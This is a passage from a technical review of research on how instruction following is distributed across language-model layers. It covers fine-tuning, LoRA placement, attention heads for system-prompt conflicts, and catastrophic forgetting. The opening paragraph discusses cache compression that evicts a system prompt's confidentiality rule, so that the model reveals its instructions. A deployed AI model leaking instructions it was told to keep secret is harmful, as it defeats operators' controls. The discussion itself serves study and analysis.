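The experiment partly tests whether later tokens can relay an instruction to the answer. The model reads the full system prompt before the software evicts anything, so the remaining tokens could already carry information about the confidentiality rule. At compression ratios where the model reveals its instructions, those tokens evidently don't preserve enough of the rule. However, the software compresses the system prompt before the user's question arrives, so the question's tokens can't attend to the complete rule and pass it on to the answer, as they could in a normal conversation.

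TOVA, which keeps the tokens that get the most attention from the last token of the text it compresses, kept a larger share of the confidentiality rule in the middle layers than elsewhere. Chen and colleagues are tentative about the idea that middle layers respond more to meaning, and attention weights alone can't show that the model uses the rule there. Evicting the rule from the middle layers in one run and from the late layers in another would test whether it does, if the rest of the system prompt stayed in the cache both times.

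## How fine-tuning builds and erodes instruction following across layers

Pruning shows which parts of a finished model are needed, but not which layers changed when the model learned to follow instructions. By the usual measures, fine-tuning on instructions changes the last layers most, which may seem surprising if the middle layers contribute most to following instructions. But training only a middle block of layers can work as well as training every layer, and later training can suppress an ability without erasing it.

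### What changes at each depth

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base models with versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no later training. They used Mistral 7B and OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

For each layer, they averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of a text, then computed how similar each pair of texts was within each model. If $\tilde K_b$ and $\tilde K_s$ are the resulting tables for the base and tuned models, after centring, their agreement is

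$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle \tilde K_b,\tilde K_s\rangle}{\lVert \tilde K_b\rVert\,\lVert \tilde K_s\rVert}$$

A CKA value of 1 means that both models arrange the texts the same way, even if fine-tuning has rotated or rescaled the whole space. In the 64-layer OLMo-2 32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the top. The distance between the two models' average states was below 1 for most layers but exceeded 12 within the last five.

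Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models themselves and measured how much each layer's attention weights changed. In the 40-layer OLMo-2 13B, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint, and passed 0.10 in the last layer. They conclude that the layers between 20 and 80 percent of the model's depth are stable and that the final layers are highly sensitive.

"Stable" is relative here. The last layer's attention weights moved only about twice as far as those in the early layers, and a CKA of 0.94 is still high. The comparison of states also favours late layers by construction. If $u_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, and $u_0$ is the token's initial vector, the difference between the tuned and base models at layer $\ell$ is

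$$h_\ell^{s}-h_\ell^{b}=\sum_{k=0}^{\ell}\left(u_k^{s}-u_k^{b}\right)$$

The state at a late layer therefore includes the changes from every layer below it. If each layer shifted the stream by the same amount in the same direction, the shift at layer 64 would be twice the shift at layer 32. Such steady growth can't explain a sudden jump in the last five layers, but the scale of the states might, because it grows sharply there in the base models too.

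Comparing weights avoids this problem, but Zhao and colleagues left out the MLPs, which hold most of a layer's weights. Averaging the states over a whole text could also hide a change at the few positions where an instruction takes effect, such as the marker that opens the answer.

### Why a stable middle is ambiguous

Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to obey "Always answer in French" but barely changes layers 8 to 24 of 32. Those layers may already have recognised the instruction, so that training only had to teach later layers to act on it. The finding that base OLMo-2 models already form instruction vectors fits this explanation. But the middle layers may instead have changed little because they contribute little to the new behaviour. We can't tell from the size of a change which explanation is right, and a small change in the right place can have a large effect.

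Zhao and colleagues tested this by swapping blocks of layers between base and tuned models. In OLMo-2 13B, swapping the first or last fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test, by 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points, while swapping middle layers raised it by 0.3. These differences are too small to show much, and MMLU hardly depends on instruction following. The researchers did not test the swapped models on IFEval, although they used its prompts to compare internal states.

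A study of a related choice shows how much behaviour can change while the components responsible stay the same. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, gave models a false statement, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", and checked whether they answered from the prompt or from memory. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters:

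| Model | Base: answers from the prompt | Tuned: answers from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% |

Despite this large shift, eight or nine of the ten heads that most affected the choice were the same before and after tuning. Switching off five of the heads that favour the prompt sharply reduced the base models' reliance on it, while switching off random heads in late layers had almost no effect. Tuning mostly adjusted the strength of existing heads. The tuned models' new scepticism was also limited. When a longer, more convincing passage made the same false claim, all the models, base and tuned, followed it at least 88 percent of the time.

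These heads were in late layers, and in Llama their median position moved only from layer 24 to layer 22 of 28. Pandere and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that instruction tuning concentrates its changes in the lower and middle layers. Both findings can be true if tuning changes the signal those layers send to the late heads. But choosing between a statement and a memory isn't the same as obeying an instruction. Tuning seems to affect the heads for written instructions more, since it brought them closer in depth to the heads for examples in Davidson and colleagues' models.

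### Training only the middle layers

Training one block of layers and leaving the others alone is a more direct test of where a model can learn a new behaviour. The usual tool is LoRA, which keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction to it:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}AB$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ are thin, with an inner dimension $r$ of perhaps 8, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a correction with $r=8$ has 65,536 learned numbers instead of 16.8 million.

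Zhao and colleagues divided each OLMo-2 model into fifths and added LoRA to different combinations of them, with nearly the same number of learned parameters each time. They tested the models on GSM8K, the school maths problems:

| Model | Best block, by depth | Score with that block | Score with all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 20–40% | 37.5% | 28% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 20–80% | 30% | 27% |
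| OLMo-2 32B | 20–60% | 32% | 29% |

Training blocks of layers at either end worked less well. Training only the lowest fifth of the 13B model gave 22 percent, and training only the top fifth of the 1B model gave 13.5 percent, compared with 19 percent when all of the 1B model's layers were trained. The 13B model showed the same pattern when it was divided into tenths and tested on recognising toxic statements. Accuracy was 45.0 percent with the lowest tenth trained, peaked at 47.7 percent with the fifth, and fell to 38.2 percent with the top tenth.

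The abstract describes the gain for the 7B model as 10.2 percent, but the scores differ by 9.5 percentage points, or about a third of the original score. It is the only large gain in the table. The researchers compared the best of several blocks with a single baseline, which favours the block. A gain of 3 points on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems is also less than two standard errors. The scores hardly rose with model size, so something in the training or scoring may have limited the larger models.

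More importantly, these gains are in maths. To check what the models retained, Zhao and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the text of IFEval, not whether they obeyed its instructions. Training the middle block kept the model closest to the base model, with a perplexity of 14.54, compared with 14.70 after training all layers (lower is better). The experiment supports the idea that middle layers are a good place to teach a model a task, but it doesn't test whether a model learns to follow instructions there.

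*System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers* (Li, 2026) kept a model's weights fixed and added new attention layers dedicated to the system prompt. In ten configurations of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the results depended on the task, but placing the new layers later was generally more effective. A new layer near the top has fewer trained layers above it to disrupt, so later placement could work better even if the original model processes its system prompt in the middle layers.

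### Training the heads that respond to conflict

Training can also target the attention heads that react when a system prompt conflicts with a user's message. *Don't Forget the Enjoin* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents one such method, FocalLoRA, and opens with the pasta case.

FocalLoRA first compares each head's attention on prompts where the two instructions agree with its attention on prompts where they conflict. It scores the difference on several measures and selects the heads that change most, which the researchers call focal heads. It then applies LoRA only to those heads' query and key matrices. This changes where the heads attend but not what they copy, much like the attention boosts that other researchers apply while a model runs. Shi and colleagues also describe an extra term in the training objective that rewards attention to the system prompt's tokens.

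Shi and colleagues report that training about 1.5 million (0.0188 percent) of a Llama model's 8 billion parameters raised its compliance with the system prompt by 35.52 percent. They don't specify in the abstract whether this is a relative increase or a gain in percentage points. A model that started at 40 percent compliance would reach about 54 percent if the increase is relative, or 76 percent if it is in percentage points.

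Some of the same researchers reported where such heads are in a related paper. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Localize, Align*, combined three measures of how a head's attention changes under conflict:

$$S=\lambda_1\Delta_{\text{size}}+\lambda_2\Delta_{\text{direction}}+\lambda_3\Delta_{\text{distribution}}$$

The first adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of attention weights, the second is 1 minus their cosine similarity, and the third is a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The highest-scoring heads were most common in layers 18 to 22 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layers 19 to 23 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. Wan and colleagues call both ranges middle layers, but the Qwen range extends past three quarters of the model's depth.

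The score may reflect differences in wording as well as conflict. The agreeing and conflicting prompts contain different user messages, so attention would differ between them even if neither contradicted the system prompt. Comparing two agreeing messages with different wording would show how much of the score comes from wording alone.

Wan and colleagues then trained LoRA on only the selected layers and tested the models in teams of agents with assigned roles. They also trained randomly chosen layers, making this one of the few studies to check whether the choice of layers matters. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B agents working together in the AutoGen framework. Accuracy is a percentage, and another language model rated how well the agents kept to their roles on a scale from 1 to 5.

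| Layers trained | MedQA accuracy | MedQA role | GPQA accuracy | GPQA role | SciBench accuracy | SciBench role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.20 | 3.03 | 7.81 | 1.81 | 1.00 | 2.21 |
| Selected | 34.80 | 3.69 | 12.05 | 2.66 | 4.21 | 2.68 |
| Random | 31.30 | 3.30 | 11.72 | 2.21 | 3.68 | 2.10 |

Training random layers produced most of the accuracy gain on GPQA and SciBench, two science tests. Training the selected layers had a clearer advantage in the role ratings, which are closer to instruction following. However, the researchers used the same kind of rating to choose the replies the model learned to prefer, so training aimed directly at this score. On SciBench, training all layers gave a role rating of 2.69, no worse than training the selected ones.

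### Tasks that later training overshadows

Fine-tuning on new tasks often weakens older abilities, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The new training may have overwritten the machinery for an old task, or the prompt may no longer activate it. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, separate the two possibilities with a formula:

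$$P(y\mid x)=\int P(y\mid\theta,x)\,P(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta$$

Here $\theta$ stands for a task, $P(\theta\mid x)$ is the probability that the model recognises that task from the prompt $x$, and $P(y\mid\theta,x)$ is the probability that it gives the answer $y$ when doing that task. Suppose a model translates correctly 90 percent of the time when it recognises a request to translate, and never gives the right answer otherwise. If further training reduces how often it recognises such requests from 90 to 30 percent, its accuracy falls from 81 to 27 percent, although its ability to translate has not changed.

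The researchers fine-tuned four chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on sequences of tasks. They tracked the models' function vectors for other tasks, which were built from the outputs of ten attention heads. The further a task's vector moved from its original direction, the more accuracy on that task tended to fall. In one sequence, this relationship was strong for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage ($R^2 = 0.873$).

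Adding the original HellaSwag vector to the residual stream of fine-tuned models raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points in one set of tests. In another case, subtracting the vector of the most recently learned task raised accuracy from 39.5 to 49.1 percent. Subtracting another task's vector could not have restored an ability that training had erased, so the ability must still have been present.

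Jiang and colleagues therefore conclude that new tasks overshadow old ones without overwriting them. The recovery was only partial, so some overwriting may also have occurred. The reported gains come from the best of five layers (3, 6, 9, 12 and 15), and choosing the best of several results tends to overstate the gain. Running the same test on the original model would show whether the vector repairs forgetting or improves HellaSwag scores in general.

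Their training method provides better evidence. It penalises changes in the outputs of the heads that make up the function vector, and a second term keeps the model's predictions close to those that the original vector would produce. Learning a series of classification tasks lowered Llama 2 7B's average score on general tests with worked examples in the prompt from 54.4 to 27.7, but only to 53.2 with the method. Adding the method to an existing penalty on changes to important weights raised the score from 38.8 to 54.7, so protecting these outputs provides a benefit that the weight penalty alone does not.

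The loss was often greatest when the model had to use its context. After fine-tuning on the classification tasks, Llama 2 7B's accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 57.9 to 47.4 percent without examples. With five examples, it fell from 59.0 to 24.2 percent, about the level of guessing among four options, so the examples now lowered accuracy. This drop reflects a loss of the ability to infer a task from examples. A model might keep more of its ability to follow a written instruction, since the two abilities depend on partly different attention heads.

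### When attention and behaviour come apart

If fine-tuning can weaken a model's use of its context, attention patterns might seem a convenient early warning. He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, tested how far one such measure can be trusted. They gave Llama 2 7B the same question after correctly labelled examples and after examples with shuffled labels. They then measured how much attention from the last token differed between the two prompts, averaged over the heads in layers 8 to 16 of 32:

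$$\mathrm{ICS}=\operatorname*{mean}_{\ell,h}\;\lVert a_{\ell,h}^{\text{correct}}-a_{\ell,h}^{\text{shuffled}}\rVert_2$$

The maximum is $\sqrt2\approx1.414$, which requires every head to put all its attention on a single token, and on a different token for each prompt.

The value was 0.516 before fine-tuning and between 0.48 and 0.50 after 5,000 steps of instruction tuning, whether the researchers trained the whole model, froze attention or froze the MLPs. In a fourth run, they added a term to the objective that rewarded a higher value. The value rose to 1.413, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 37.1 percent early in training to 27.9 percent, close to guessing. The heads had learned to attend sharply to different tokens, but not to useful ones. The token with the most attention was a label 58 percent of the time before training and 26 percent afterwards.

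He and Hu emphasise that this extra sensitivity did not help the model use correct examples. On their main test, accuracy with correct labels was 1 point lower than with shuffled ones. But the gap was also close to zero in the three ordinary runs, at 0.5 to 3.5 points, so this test had little chance of detecting a difference. On an easier test with arbitrary labels, the gap was large in every run:

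| Model | Attention measure | Accuracy gained from correct labels (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.516 | 30.6 |
| Attention frozen | 0.492 | 30.2 |
| MLPs frozen | 0.482 | 27.5 |
| Whole model trained | 0.500 | 18.8 |
| Trained to raise the measure | 1.413 | 35.2 |

By this test, the model whose attention the researchers had distorted used its examples at least as well as the others. In the row for ordinary training, the attention measure hardly changed, but the benefit of correct labels fell by more than a third. Fine-tuning may therefore weaken a model's use of its context while attention in the middle layers looks much the same, though this result is only suggestive because the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

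The experiment concerns examples rather than written instructions, but it is relevant to FocalLoRA, whose objective also rewards a pattern of attention. Only the compliance score can show whether FocalLoRA worked, because its training directly rewards attention to the system prompt, and an increase in that attention would be poor evidence of success.

### Forgetting in the output embeddings

Some forgetting may arise mostly in a model's output embeddings rather than its layers. These embeddings are learned vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary, that the model compares with its final state to choose the next token. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traces much of the forgetting in its experiments to the output embeddings of tokens that rarely appear in the new training data.

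If $h$ is the final state, $w_t$ the output embedding of token $t$, $p_t$ the probability that the model gives it, and $y$ the correct token, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t}=\left(p_t-\mathbf 1[t=y]\right)h$$

When a token never appears as the correct answer, training only ever pushes its embedding away from the current state. Each push is tiny because $p_t$ is tiny, but the common optimiser Adam makes it much larger. Adam divides the average recent gradient $\hat m$ by its typical size $\sqrt{\hat v}$:

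$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

With a steady gradient of one millionth, the step is 99 percent of the learning rate $\eta$ when $\epsilon$ is the usual $10^{-8}$, but only about 1 percent when $\epsilon$ is $10^{-4}$.

Han and colleagues trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on Korean text and measured forgetting as the rise in prediction error on English text and code. In five of six models, freezing the output embeddings with the smallest gradients removed 31 to 51 percent of the forgetting without impairing the learning of Korean. Raising $\epsilon$ only for the output embeddings removed 39 to 68 percent of the forgetting in seven models of up to 12 billion parameters.

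Instruction tuning gave a different picture. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models on Alpaca, a set of English instructions and replies, and on its Korean counterpart, KoAlpaca. The table shows how much forgetting each change removed, in percent:

| Change during training | 410M, English | 410M, Korean | 1.4B, English | 1.4B, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze attention | 16.0 | 42.7 | 7.0 | 30.2 |
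| Freeze MLPs | 27.9 | 8.2 | 39.7 | 47.8 |
| Freeze output embeddings | 2.7 | −3.7 | 0.3 | −1.6 |
| Raise $\epsilon$ for output embeddings | 14.6 | 29.8 | 5.6 | 33.1 |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile because freezing all the output embeddings also stops the rare ones from drifting, yet it did not reduce forgetting on the Korean data. Perhaps the rest of the model had to change more because the embeddings of common Korean tokens were frozen. Whatever the reason, where forgetting occurs depends on which other parts of the model can change.

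Freezing attention changed how well the models learned to predict the new replies by at most 1 percent. Freezing the MLPs on the Korean data reduced that learning by 16 to 23 percent. In these small models, changes to attention therefore did considerable damage to old abilities and contributed little to the new one. Han and colleagues leave open how much of the forgetting attention itself caused, because the shares from different freezes overlap and don't add up to the total. They also froze attention in every layer at once and scored predictions instead of compliance, so the result is not evidence about the middle layers or instruction following.

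The two accounts also differ on whether forgetting can be repaired after training. Jiang and colleagues restored part of a lost ability by adding a vector to the trained model, while Han and colleagues reversed less than 5 percent of the forgetting by editing the shifted embeddings. The training data may explain the difference. Han and colleagues trained on Korean text, which leaves much of the vocabulary for English and code unused, so the embeddings of those tokens drift. Jiang and colleagues mostly trained on tasks closer to the ones they tested, where a model could keep its vocabulary intact and still fail to recognise which task the prompt requires.
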